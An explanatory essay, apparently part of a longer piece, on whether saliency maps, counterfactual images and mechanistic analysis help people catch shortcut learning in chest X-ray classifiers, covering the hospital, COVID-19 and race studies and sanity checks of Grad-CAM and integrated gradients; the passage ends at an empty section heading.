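# Does understanding how vision models work help people oversee medical imaging AI?

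## How imaging models are checked and what an explanation could add

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an X-ray, a scan or a photographed tissue slide and returns a score for each disease it covers. Developers make one by training a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. They give it thousands of images with known diagnoses and adjust the weights until its scores fit those diagnoses. Nobody writes down the rule that the trained network applies, so people can't find faults in the rule by reading it.

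Overseeing such a model means having people check it before and during use who can reject its answer, repair it or withdraw it. Many researchers hope that explanations of how a model works will help those people do this better. The radiology resident Khosravi argues in *Beyond Explainability* that studying a model's internals could let people audit how it arrives at a prediction as well as what it predicts. Whether explanations help in practice has to be tested, and the answer depends a good deal on what the same people could have found out without them.

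### One X-ray, from pixels to a score

*TorchXRayVision* (2021) describes an open-source library of chest X-ray models that researchers still run experiments on. Its standard model shrinks an X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels and rescales the brightness values, so the network receives a grid of 50,176 numbers.

The network is convolutional, meaning that it slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where the pixels match the filter's pattern, such as a bright diagonal edge. The sums form a new grid that maps where the pattern occurs. Each subsequent layer slides its own filters over the previous layer's maps, and the later layers respond to complicated patterns such as the border of a heart. These intermediate numbers are the model's internal activity. Near the end,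 the network condenses them into a single list, and a last layer turns the list into 18 scores, one per finding. For one sample image, the scores include 0.36 for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and 0.72 for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material).

A score becomes a yes or a no only when someone sets a threshold. The library's developers take, for each disease, the raw score *t* at which the share of sick patients flagged exceeds the share of healthy patients flagged by the widest margin. Then they stretch the scale so that *t* lands on 0.5:

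$$f(x)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{x}{2t} & x\le t\\[6pt] 1-\dfrac{1-x}{2(1-t)} & x>t\end{cases}$$

With *t* = 0.2, a raw score of 0.1 becomes 0.25 and a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.75. The 0.75 is a position relative to the threshold, though a reader could easily mistake it for a 75% chance of disease.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which works differently. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) applies a common version to chest X-rays. This version cuts the 224-by-224 image into 196 square patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. It adds one extra list, the class token, which starts with no image content and ends as the summary that the last layer uses to compute the scores. Before that last layer, the lists pass through 12 others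 with 12 attention heads each, 144 heads in all. A head computes how much weight to give each patch, with all the weights adding up to 1, and passes on the weighted average of the patches' contents. A head that spread its weight evenly would give each patch about 0.005.

Convolutional networks have closeness built in because each filter covers neighbouring pixels. Information from a far corner of the image has to pass through many layers before it meets information from the lungs. In a transformer, an attention head in the very first layer can draw on any patch, but the model has to learn spatial relations from the training data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the transformer trailed comparable convolutional networks by a few percentage points until they trained it on 14 million images or more. Partly for that reason, convolutional networks remain the most widely used type in radiology,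 according to the review *Clinical AI in Radiology*. Attention heads are attractive for oversight because an investigator can list them, inspect them and switch them off one at a time. In both designs, anything in the frame can affect the score, including areas outside the lungs.

### Accurate for the wrong reason

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the disease. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual sources in chest X-rays. Text markers and image quality differ between hospitals and wards. Age, sex and body size are visible in the image and correlate with many diseases. Tubes and pacemakers are easier to detect than the illness that led a doctor to insert them. Cooke and colleagues think people underrate other diseases as a source of shortcuts. Sick patients tend to have several findings at once, so a model can use one to predict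 another.

A model can score well on a test by relying on a shortcut. Suppose a hospital tests a pneumonia model on 1,000 of its own X-rays, 200 from patients with pneumonia and 800 from patients without. Staff X-ray the sickest patients in bed, using a machine that stamps PORTABLE in the corner of the image. The stamp appears on 180 of the 200 pneumonia images and 80 of the other 800. A model that predicted pneumonia only when the stamp was present, and always then, would correctly classify 180 images with pneumonia and 720 without, an accuracy of 90%.

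The model's AUROC is also misleadingly high. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Here the diseased case has the stamp and the healthy one lacks it in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs, and another 18% are ties, so the AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. Yet the model misses all 20 pneumonia patients without a stamp, so its worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy in the group of patients where it does worst, is zero. At a hospital whose machines add no stamp, every patient would get the same low score and the AUROC would fall to 0.5. With the same mix of patients, accuracy would still be 80%, because the model would call everyone healthy and 80% of them are.

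Müller and Berens (2026) deliberately created this situation in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. They trained a model to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, on X-rays selected so that the patient's sex and the diagnosis went together in 95% of cases. The model reached an AUROC of 0.79 both on the ordinary test images and on images where sex and diagnosis had no connection. Its score fell to 0.46 only when the researchers reversed the connection. A test therefore exposes a shortcut only if it differs from the training data in the right way and by enough. When they rebalanced the training images, the three scores became 0.88, 0.88 and 0.84, which means the shortcut had been lowering performance even on the tests that did not reveal it.

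The standard precaution is an external test, which measures the model on patients from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. Cooke and colleagues ran one on a TorchXRayVision model whose training images all came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUROC at home and in three outside collections was:

| Finding | NIH | MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | CheXpert (Stanford) | PadChest (Spain) |
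|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Pneumonia | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

The scores in the NIH column are probably somewhat too high, since the model may have trained on some of the test images, but the pattern across collections is still informative. For an enlarged heart, the model's AUROC falls sharply in two American collections and barely changes in the Spanish one. A shortcut that stopped working could cause such a drop, but so could sicker patients, different machines or different labelling habits, and the AUROC isn't enough to identify the cause. The Spanish result doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because one may happen to work there too. An explanation could help if it revealed the cause of the drop.

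### Who checks, and when

The developer checks an imaging model first, and a regulator reviews the evidence before the product goes on sale. In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports on a 67-page draft in which the FDA asks manufacturers to manage these devices over their whole life. An FDA agenda lists the final version among guidance still to come. The developer also has the model's weights and training images. A hospital that buys the model usually gets only its outputs and perhaps a coloured overlay, so it mostly depends on the developer for more thorough kinds of explanation.

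The clinician then checks the model's output at each reading. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how radiologists at the Mayo Clinic review the output of four in-house programs in a viewer with three buttons: accept, rework and reject. This check depends on trust calibration, which means relying on a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. If a model errs on 10 images in 100, a radiologist who accepts everything makes 10 errors, and one with perfect calibration makes none. An explanation that merely makes people accept more answers will also make them accept wrong ones they would otherwise have rejected, which is called over-reliance.

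Some developers would like to drop this check for easy cases. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a British article on letting software report normal X-rays alone, warns that this could affect hospitals' quality audits as well as individual patients. The audits rely partly on comparing readings, and without a radiologist's reading there is nothing to compare. The article suggests having radiologists report a random sample of the images that the software classifies as normal.

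Hospitals keep checking a model for as long as they use it. In 2026 the American College of Radiology approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI, which advises hospitals to test a model locally before deployment, monitor it for drift (a gradual loss of performance) and define rules for stopping it. Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, say these local checks are needed because a model's performance depends on the hospital's scanners, protocols and patients. They want each hospital to decide in advance who can pause or retire a model, and they warn against assuming that the vendor's threshold suits every hospital. A hospital may be able to adjust the threshold itself, but retraining the model will almost always require the vendor and a regulatory review.

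Much of what such monitoring catches is unrelated to how a model works inside. Cook and colleagues monitor 17 programs that together run more than 10,000 times a week, most of them for outlining organs or processing images. Simply counting each program's weekly runs revealed two faults, each when a count fell to zero. In one case, someone had changed the text description attached to a type of scan, so the scans no longer reached the software. In the other, changes to the computer systems had cut the program off, and the team replaced it. Few hospitals are this organised, though. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 feasibility study, describes monitoring in practice as often manual, reactive and ad hoc.

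### Four kinds of explanation

A saliency map, or heat map, is a coloured overlay meant to show which parts of an image influenced the output. It gives a location, and the viewer has to infer which feature there mattered. Khosravi points out that if the map highlights a hip joint, the model may be responding to the width of the joint space, the shape of the bone or something else in the same place.

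A counterfactual image is a version of the image altered just enough to change the output, which shows what the model responds to. Cooke and colleagues use a variant in which they add one chosen disease to a healthy X-ray with an image generator and record how all the scores change. Adding pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) shifted the scores for hernia, which it should not. The method depends on the quality of the edits, and when they asked for edema, the generator also enlarged the heart in 92% of cases. That is medically reasonable, since the two often occur together, but it means that a rise in the heart score after such an edit may be correct.

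Other explanations use terms clinicians already know. The software reports named concepts, such as "blunted lung margin", that supposedly led to the score, or it retrieves similar past cases with known diagnoses.

Mechanistic analysis is the study of what a model's internal parts contribute to its output, which investigators test by changing those parts. A part may be an attention head or a feature, which is a pattern of activity that responds to one recognisable thing, such as a tube. Investigators often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. The basic test is ablation, which means switching a part off and seeing whether the output changes.

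People use the word "mechanistic" loosely. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) count four meanings, from a strict one that requires causal evidence to one that covers all research on interpreting AI models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts a strict definition by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, under which an explanation must concern real parts of the model, trace a causal chain step by step and make predictions that could fail. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) present their work on a chest X-ray model as mechanistic interpretability, but they evaluate its features by correlation, by entropy and by having another AI model name them. These measures can show that a feature accompanies a finding, but not that it affects the score, which is what matters to someone who wants to repair the model. From here on, "mechanistic" implies that somebody changed a part of the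 model and measured the result, and a feature that has only been named counts only as a lead.

All four kinds raise the question of faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation reflects what the model computes, whether or not it looks plausible. If a saliency map for the PORTABLE model highlighted the lungs, a radiologist would find it reassuring even though it was false.

### When an explanation counts as help

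In every case that follows, an explanation counts as helping oversight if it lets someone catch or fix an error that they would have missed with ordinary testing alone. Catching an error includes overruling a model's wrong answer while reading a scan, and fixing one includes restricting or withdrawing a model that would otherwise have stayed in use.

Ordinary testing is a strong alternative to explanation methods. It includes external tests, separate results for groups of patients, and experiments that cover part of the image. *Mask of Truth*, a 2025 study of convolutional networks, compared AUROC with different regions masked and found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-ray models from AUROC alone. The same comparison gave no sign of a shortcut in models that detect glaucoma, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. But the explanation method had its own weakness there, because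 a model can use the wrong feature within the correct region.

In the PORTABLE example, anyone who thought to sort the results by stamp would find the problem in minutes, and a heat map would add nothing. The map would help if nobody had thought to do this and a bright patch over the corner of the image led a developer to check. It would also help if an external test had already shown a drop in performance that nobody could explain, and the map led the developer to crop out the stamp and retrain. But even a faithful map does not help a radiologist who sees it, reports more confidence in the model and keeps accepting the same wrong answers.

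## Pneumonia and COVID-19 models that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether an X-ray model still worked outside the hospitals that supplied its training images. They knew of no earlier study that had checked this for radiology. They gathered 158,323 frontal chest X-rays: 112,120 from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana. They trained a convolutional network on images from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept a fifth of the patients at each site for testing. They trained no pneumonia model on the Indiana images, which served as the external test.

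### A pneumonia model at three hospital systems

The AUROC for pneumonia came out as follows:

| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

A model trained at the NIH and one trained at Mount Sinai each did worse at the other site, by more than chance would explain. These two models had smaller drops at Indiana, which could be due to chance because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

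The model trained on both hospitals scored 0.733 on NIH patients and 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients, but 0.931 when the researchers pooled the same images. Pooling added pairs to the comparison in which the sick patient came from one hospital and the healthy patient from the other. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of the NIH's, so a model could rank most of those mixed pairs correctly by giving every Mount Sinai patient a higher score than every NIH patient.

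After outside reviewers had seen the analysis, Zech and colleagues tested how well the hospital alone predicts pneumonia. They scored each image only by the pneumonia rate at its hospital and got an AUROC of 0.861. Their reported accuracies imply that about 92% of the pneumonia images in the pooled test set came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from the NIH. In a random pair of one image with pneumonia and one without, the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH about 74% of the time (0.92 × 0.80). In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, which makes a tie and counts half. The AUROC is therefore about 0.74 + 0.12 = 0.86.

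A network can only use the hospital as a cue if it can identify where an X-ray was taken, and this proved very easy. A network trained to identify the hospital was correct on 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. Another network sorted Mount Sinai's portable X-rays into inpatient wards and emergency department with no errors on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a model built for one hospital could use location as a cue.

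Showing that a model can identify the hospital doesn't prove that the pneumonia model did. The best evidence that it did is an experiment in which Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. With a pneumonia rate of 5% at both hospitals, the model scored 0.739 on pooled test images and 0.732 at Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the pooled images and 0.641 at Indiana. Reversing the imbalance gave 0.849 and 0.683. The Indiana figures are rough, again because of the 39 cases, but both imbalances made the hospital a better clue to pneumonia and raised the pooled score without raising the Indiana score.

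The shortcut probably doesn't fully explain the drops in the first table. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, and most had their X-rays taken in bed, while Indiana's were all outpatients. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist had only raised the possibility. The model trained on both hospitals scored highest of the three at Indiana, so a hospital that chose it may have made the right choice among them, even though it would have greatly overestimated the model's accuracy.

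### What the heat maps added in 2018

It is fairly clear that Zech and colleagues first tested the pneumonia models across hospitals, and only afterwards planned the analysis of whether a network could detect which hospital an image came from. The heat maps belonged to that later analysis and explained the network that identified hospitals, not the one that detected pneumonia.

For those maps, the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into a 7-by-7 grid and computed how strongly each square pointed to the NIH. On average, 36 of the 49 squares were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The strongest signals came from the corners, where technicians place a metal token to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the token would still have left plenty of other clues. The maps also did not show every difference between the two Mount Sinai departments.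 The emergency department's scanner stored its images with black and white inverted, which the team noticed only by looking through the images by hand.

Zech made a stronger case for heat maps in a blog post, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, which shows maps for models that predict disease. Each square's value compares the chance of disease judged from that square alone with the dataset average. For one patient, the model put the risk of pneumonia at 5%, higher than for about 97% of the images. The suspicious area was in the lower right lung, but the map gave negative values to two of its most worrying parts. The squares that raised the score most were along the bottom edge of the image. On other images, the word PORTABLE and the side markers raised the score.

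This is the real version of the PORTABLE example, and here a map could reveal a shortcut that an external test would miss. Hospitals everywhere use portable machines for their sickest patients, so a model that relies on the label may still perform well at a new hospital. Sorting the results by stamp is harder here than in that example because the NIH release doesn't record which images were portable, so someone would have had to think of reading the labels off the images. Zech doesn't say whether he saw these maps before or after the external tests. The post also doesn't include an experiment that removes the label and measures the change, so the maps give good reason to suspect a shortcut but don't prove there is one.

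### COVID-19 models that relied on arrows and lettering

In the first year of the pandemic, researchers built thousands of AI systems to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays and CT scans. But the 2025 article *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review that found a lack of clinically viable models a year after the disease appeared. The article names shortcut learning as a major reason.

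Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee at the University of Washington audited X-ray models of this kind and published the results in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (Allen School, 2021). Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, which draws on interviews with DeGrave and Janizek, reports that most teams had published instructions for building their models but not the models themselves. Because training is partly random, the same instructions can produce many different models. The auditors therefore built one representative model and made small changes to it to produce hundreds for testing.

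The way a team assembles its images can make this problem much worse than it was for pneumonia. In the pneumonia study, the disease was nearly thirty times as common at one hospital as at the other. If one source supplies all the COVID-19 patients and another supplies all the rest, the rates are 100% and 0%, and a model trained on those images can predict the diagnosis perfectly from any visible difference between the sources, without using any information from the lungs. DeGrave and Janizek therefore advise that every institution in a study contribute X-rays both with and without COVID-19.

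Here too, the auditors first tested their models on new, external datasets. After seeing performance fall, they tried to pinpoint the shortcuts using three methods, and each method added something different.

Some saliency maps highlighted the lungs, as a doctor would hope, while others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image. An arrow is fairly easy to interpret, since somebody drew it on the image after the X-ray was taken. A highlighted corner is harder to interpret because it could reflect a marker, the edge of the frame or how the patient was standing.

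The auditors then used image generators to make X-rays without COVID-19 look like X-rays with it, and the reverse. When they fed the altered images to the original models, the diagnosis typically switched. DeGrave concluded that the generators had changed features the models used. This test is better evidence than a map because it changes the input and measures the effect on the output. But a generator may alter many features at once, and a switched diagnosis doesn't show which of them mattered.

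The researchers tested whether the models depended on one feature, the text written on the X-rays, by editing the images by hand. They took pairs of X-rays, one with COVID-19 and one without, and swapped the text between them. The models' performance changed, which confirmed that they depended on the text. The maps helped the researchers choose what to swap, but the edit was needed to confirm the dependence.

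The fall in performance was already reason enough to keep such a model away from patients. The explanations added a cause that a developer could act on, by masking the text or finding images without arrows, but it is less clear that a developer needed to know the cause. Janizek told Physics World that changing the model's design made little difference, whereas changing the data and collecting better data made a very sizable one. A team could have decided to collect better data based on the external test alone. The explanations probably mattered most for persuasion, since a picture of a model responding to an arrow is harder to dismiss than a drop in AUROC.

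### Race, with no region to point to

Heat maps worked as well as they did on the COVID-19 models because arrows and lettering appear in one place on an image. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) studied a signal that isn't confined to one place. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally believe nobody can tell from an X-ray. On chest X-rays, the networks identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.99 on images from the training hospitals and 0.96 to 0.98 on images from elsewhere. Race prediction also worked on chest CT scans and mammograms, though somewhat less well.

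The researchers tried to explain this with factors a doctor might think of. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave 0.61 at most. Combining age, sex, disease and body build gave 0.65. Clipping the brightest pixels, to remove information about bone density, left the image model's AUROC at about 0.95. However, a network trained on images with diseases balanced between the groups reached only 0.75, so disease may contribute more than the other checks suggest.

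Gichoya and colleagues then tested whether the signal that networks used to predict race came from a particular part of the image. When they divided the images into a 3-by-3 grid, removing any one patch made little difference, and in most cases a single patch did almost as well as the whole image. Covering the regions that saliency maps had highlighted lowered the AUROC, but it stayed at 0.67 or above. The maps had evidently marked areas that contributed, but the rest of the image still carried part of the signal. Networks could even predict race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. The team described the saliency maps and the experiments on patches and CT slices as "non-contributory".

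An external test would not have revealed the problem either, since the networks performed nearly as well at new hospitals. The team found the signal because they suspected it was there and trained a network to detect it, much as Zech and colleagues had done with hospitals. This method needs no map, but someone must name the attribute in advance, and it must be recorded for enough patients.

As with the hospitals, a network's ability to predict race doesn't prove that a pneumonia model uses that information. Gichoya and colleagues say they established no new differences in accuracy between racial groups, but they were worried because other researchers had already found such differences in chest X-ray models. They mainly recommend reporting a model's performance separately by race, sex and age. This ordinary test can detect the harm even if nobody works out where in the image the signal for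 race lies.

The finding may not hold for every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a 2022 study of heart ultrasound videos, found that networks could predict age and sex, including at other institutions, but predicted race less accurately, and those predictions transferred poorly. The race predictions seemed to rely on known differences between the groups of patients. It is still unclear whether X-rays contain a deeper signal or a mixture of many weak ones.

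### How common the problem is in 2025 and 2026

Models still routinely perform worse at new hospitals. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review from 2025, covers six models with both internal and external results, and all six did at least slightly worse on external data. Six models is a small sample, but Rafferty and Rajan (2025) ran a larger experiment in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*. They trained seven types of network on each of four public X-ray collections and tested them on the other three. Performance fell substantially, even though they had restricted the images to one standard view to remove an obvious source of difference. Two radiologists who reviewed a sample of the labels disagreed with many of them, so some of the loss may come from inconsistent labels.

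Cooke and colleagues tested for shortcuts more directly by trying their edited X-rays on several models. In every model, the scores changed for diseases they had not added. Two of these were foundation models, large models that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. The less affected of the two, Ark+, still raised its scores for all the other findings when the researchers added a lung mass. These results probably overstate the problem somewhat, because the edits had side effects. But *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 article on software for detecting shortcuts, points out that a shortcut in a foundation model can spread to every product built on it, so these models still deserve attention. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) addresses the same concern for a model trained on images paired with text, with chest drains as a typical example.

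A subtler version of the pooling effect may exist inside a single dataset. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) uses clinical text to sort patients by how likely they were to have a finding. For atelectasis, the AUROC was 0.848 in the quarter of patients least likely to have it and 0.725 in the quarter most likely to have it. For edema, it fell from 0.908 to 0.826. The drop may instead occur because patients with a high prior risk are harder to tell apart. Either way, a developer's single reported AUROC can be too optimistic for the patients whose doctors most suspect the disease.

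These studies mostly concern research models trained on a handful of public collections, and none counted shortcuts in products that hospitals have bought. Their results therefore can't be used to estimate the share of radiology models in use that rely on a shortcut. Müller and Berens found that reliance on a shortcut depended on how strongly it correlated with the diagnosis in the training data, which suggests that the share will vary a great deal with how carefully developers choose their images.

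Chest X-ray collections still differ in ways that could let a model learn the hospital shortcut, as they did in 2018. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to identify which of four public collections an X-ray came from, where guessing would be right a quarter of the time. They gave all images the same size and file format, cropped them to the lungs and blacked out the upper corners, where markers usually sit. Their best network scored 99.3 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false identifications. It scored 99.0 when the images showed only the lungs, heart and nearby vessels. With only the outlines of the organs, the score was still 88.6, perhaps because the collections contain different kinds of patients.

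Dack and Dai also made heat maps for these networks. On the cropped images and those showing only the lungs and heart, the maps highlighted the lungs and heart, as a radiologist would hope, even though the networks had learned only to tell one collection from another.

<!-- Note for the editor, not for print: the DeGrave, Janizek and Lee study is told only from Physics World and the Allen School. The preprint copy (S8) and the thesis adapting it (S10) were left unused, because the researcher's note records that a tool marked the preprint "not to be used" and leaves open whether that covers copies of the text. The exact make-up of the COVID-19 datasets and the AUROC figures are therefore missing and can be added if those sources are cleared. -->

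## Testing saliency maps on chest X-rays

A heat map can highlight the lungs and heart even when the network only tells X-ray collections apart, so radiologists need a way to know when to trust one. Researchers have tested the maps by scrambling the model, altering the image and comparing the highlighted areas with radiologists' outlines. These tests measure different things, so a method can do well on one and badly on another.

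### How Grad-CAM and integrated gradients work

Most of the tests include Grad-CAM, a method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). It starts from the feature maps of the network's last convolutional layer, the grids of numbers that record where each pattern occurs. For every square of a feature map, the software computes the gradient of the class score, meaning how strongly the score responds to a small rise in that square's number. The average gradient over feature map $A^k$ becomes that map's weight. The software then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the results square by square and sets negative totals to zero. For a class $c$ with score $y^c$ and feature maps of $Z$ squares:

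$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Suppose a pneumonia model has only two feature maps, each with four squares:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\2&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose also that the gradient of the pneumonia score is 0.5 everywhere in $A^1$ and −0.25 everywhere in $A^2$. The averages, and therefore the weights, are 0.5 and −0.25. The top left square gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.25 × 0 = 2, and the other squares follow in the same way:

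$$0.5A^1-0.25A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}\ \longrightarrow\ L=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The top left square is the brightest on the overlay. The top right square contains evidence against pneumonia, but the viewer can't distinguish it from a square with no evidence.

The map is also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it had 14 by 14 squares, so on an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide each square would span about 140 pixels. Software then enlarges the map and blends the squares, which makes it look more precise than it is.

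Integrated gradients gives a value to each pixel instead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed it to fix a fault in plain gradients. Imagine a score that rises from 0 to 1 as one pixel's value goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. If the pixel's value is 2, the gradient is zero because a small change would make no difference, yet the pixel is responsible for the whole score. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline image $x'$, often a black one, changes it gradually into the real image $x$, and averages the gradient along the way:

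$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+t\,(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the pixel's change of 2 gives the correct credit, 1. Over a whole image, the pixels' credits add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score.

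The baseline affects the result, though. With a black baseline, any black pixel in the X-ray gets a value of zero, no matter how the model uses it. This is a problem for pneumothorax, a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall, because air looks dark on an X-ray.

### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed testing a saliency method by making a map for a trained network, replacing the network's weights with random numbers and making the map again. If the map stays the same, it can't have been explaining what the network learned, because replacing the weights erases all of that. They replaced the weights layer by layer, from the output back towards the image, in networks that classify photographs, clothing and handwritten digits.

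Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers scrambled. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM map, also failed. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of the values in its maps changed almost at once, but the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers, so someone looking at the overlay could easily have missed that the model no longer worked.

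Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can memorise but can't learn anything general from. Guided Backprop's maps changed in this test, but they still highlighted plausible parts of the image. Some saliency maps looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a model. This is a particular concern for X-rays because the ribs and the border of the heart have many sharp edges. Asking clinicians which maps look right doesn't help either, since eye specialists rated Guided Backprop highly in one study that Arun and colleagues cite.

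In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the result depends on the task as well as the method. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so the maps for a trained network and a random one may both correctly highlight the digit. They designed tasks in which the trained network's map should differ from the random one's. In one, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the espresso. Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one, so it passed this test.

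Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map that ignores the model is useless for finding faults in it. But they doubt that the test can rank methods, since both methods they tried passed once the task was suitable. Their objection is convincing but doesn't fully resolve the concerns about Guided Backprop, because their evidence is mainly example maps compared by eye and they did not examine the shuffled-label test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) partly supports the original findings. In its image experiments, every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to scrambling, although the results depended on how the researchers chose the random weights.

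Chest X-rays put the objection to a practical test. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, scrambled networks that detect pneumothorax and pneumonia. They passed a method if the scrambled network's map differed from the original at least as much as two different patients' maps usually differ from each other. Their results for five of the methods differ considerably from those of 2018:

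| Method | Adebayo and colleagues, everyday images | Arun and colleagues, pneumothorax | Arun and colleagues, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Guided Backprop | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Integrated gradients | Mixed | Fail | Fail |

The two teams used different pass marks, which may explain some of the disagreement. But the two chest X-ray columns use the same pass mark, and plain gradients still failed on one disease and passed on the other. *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2024) applied the same kind of test to AI that diagnoses bone and joint problems, and integrated gradients passed there. A pass on someone else's model therefore doesn't show that a method is sound on a developer's own model, and the test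 is easy enough to repeat.

### Altering the image

A map should also change when a change in the image alters the model's reasons for its answer. *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2024) tested seven methods on 191,229 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection and 7,022 brain MRI images. It used adversarial changes, which are small alterations calculated to have a large effect on a model.

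The researchers designed some alterations to change the prediction and measured whether the map changed too, then did the reverse with alterations designed to change the map. They summarised the results for each set as a correlation, where 1 means the map and prediction always changed in proportion. On the chest X-rays, the best method reached only 0.25 for alterations targeting the prediction and 0.12 for those targeting the map.

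They also tested a commercial vendor's prototype without access to its internals. Their alterations lowered its AUROC by 8.6% but did not change its saliency maps. Two radiologists looked at 270 pairs of X-rays and correctly identified the altered images less than 44.8% of the time, so a reader is unlikely to notice such a change in the image.

Computer-calculated alterations are a worst case, and ordinary variation between scanners may do much less harm. A faithful map may also stay the same while the score changes. If every number in the two feature maps above fell by half, the evidence for pneumonia would also fall by half, but the squares would keep the same relative brightness. Zhang and colleagues measured changes with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how two maps distribute their total across the image and ignores the size of the total. Some of the low correlation could therefore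 come from maps that showed the right location but not the amount of evidence. A radiologist still can't use an overlay as a warning if it looks the same before and after the model's answer goes wrong.

### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

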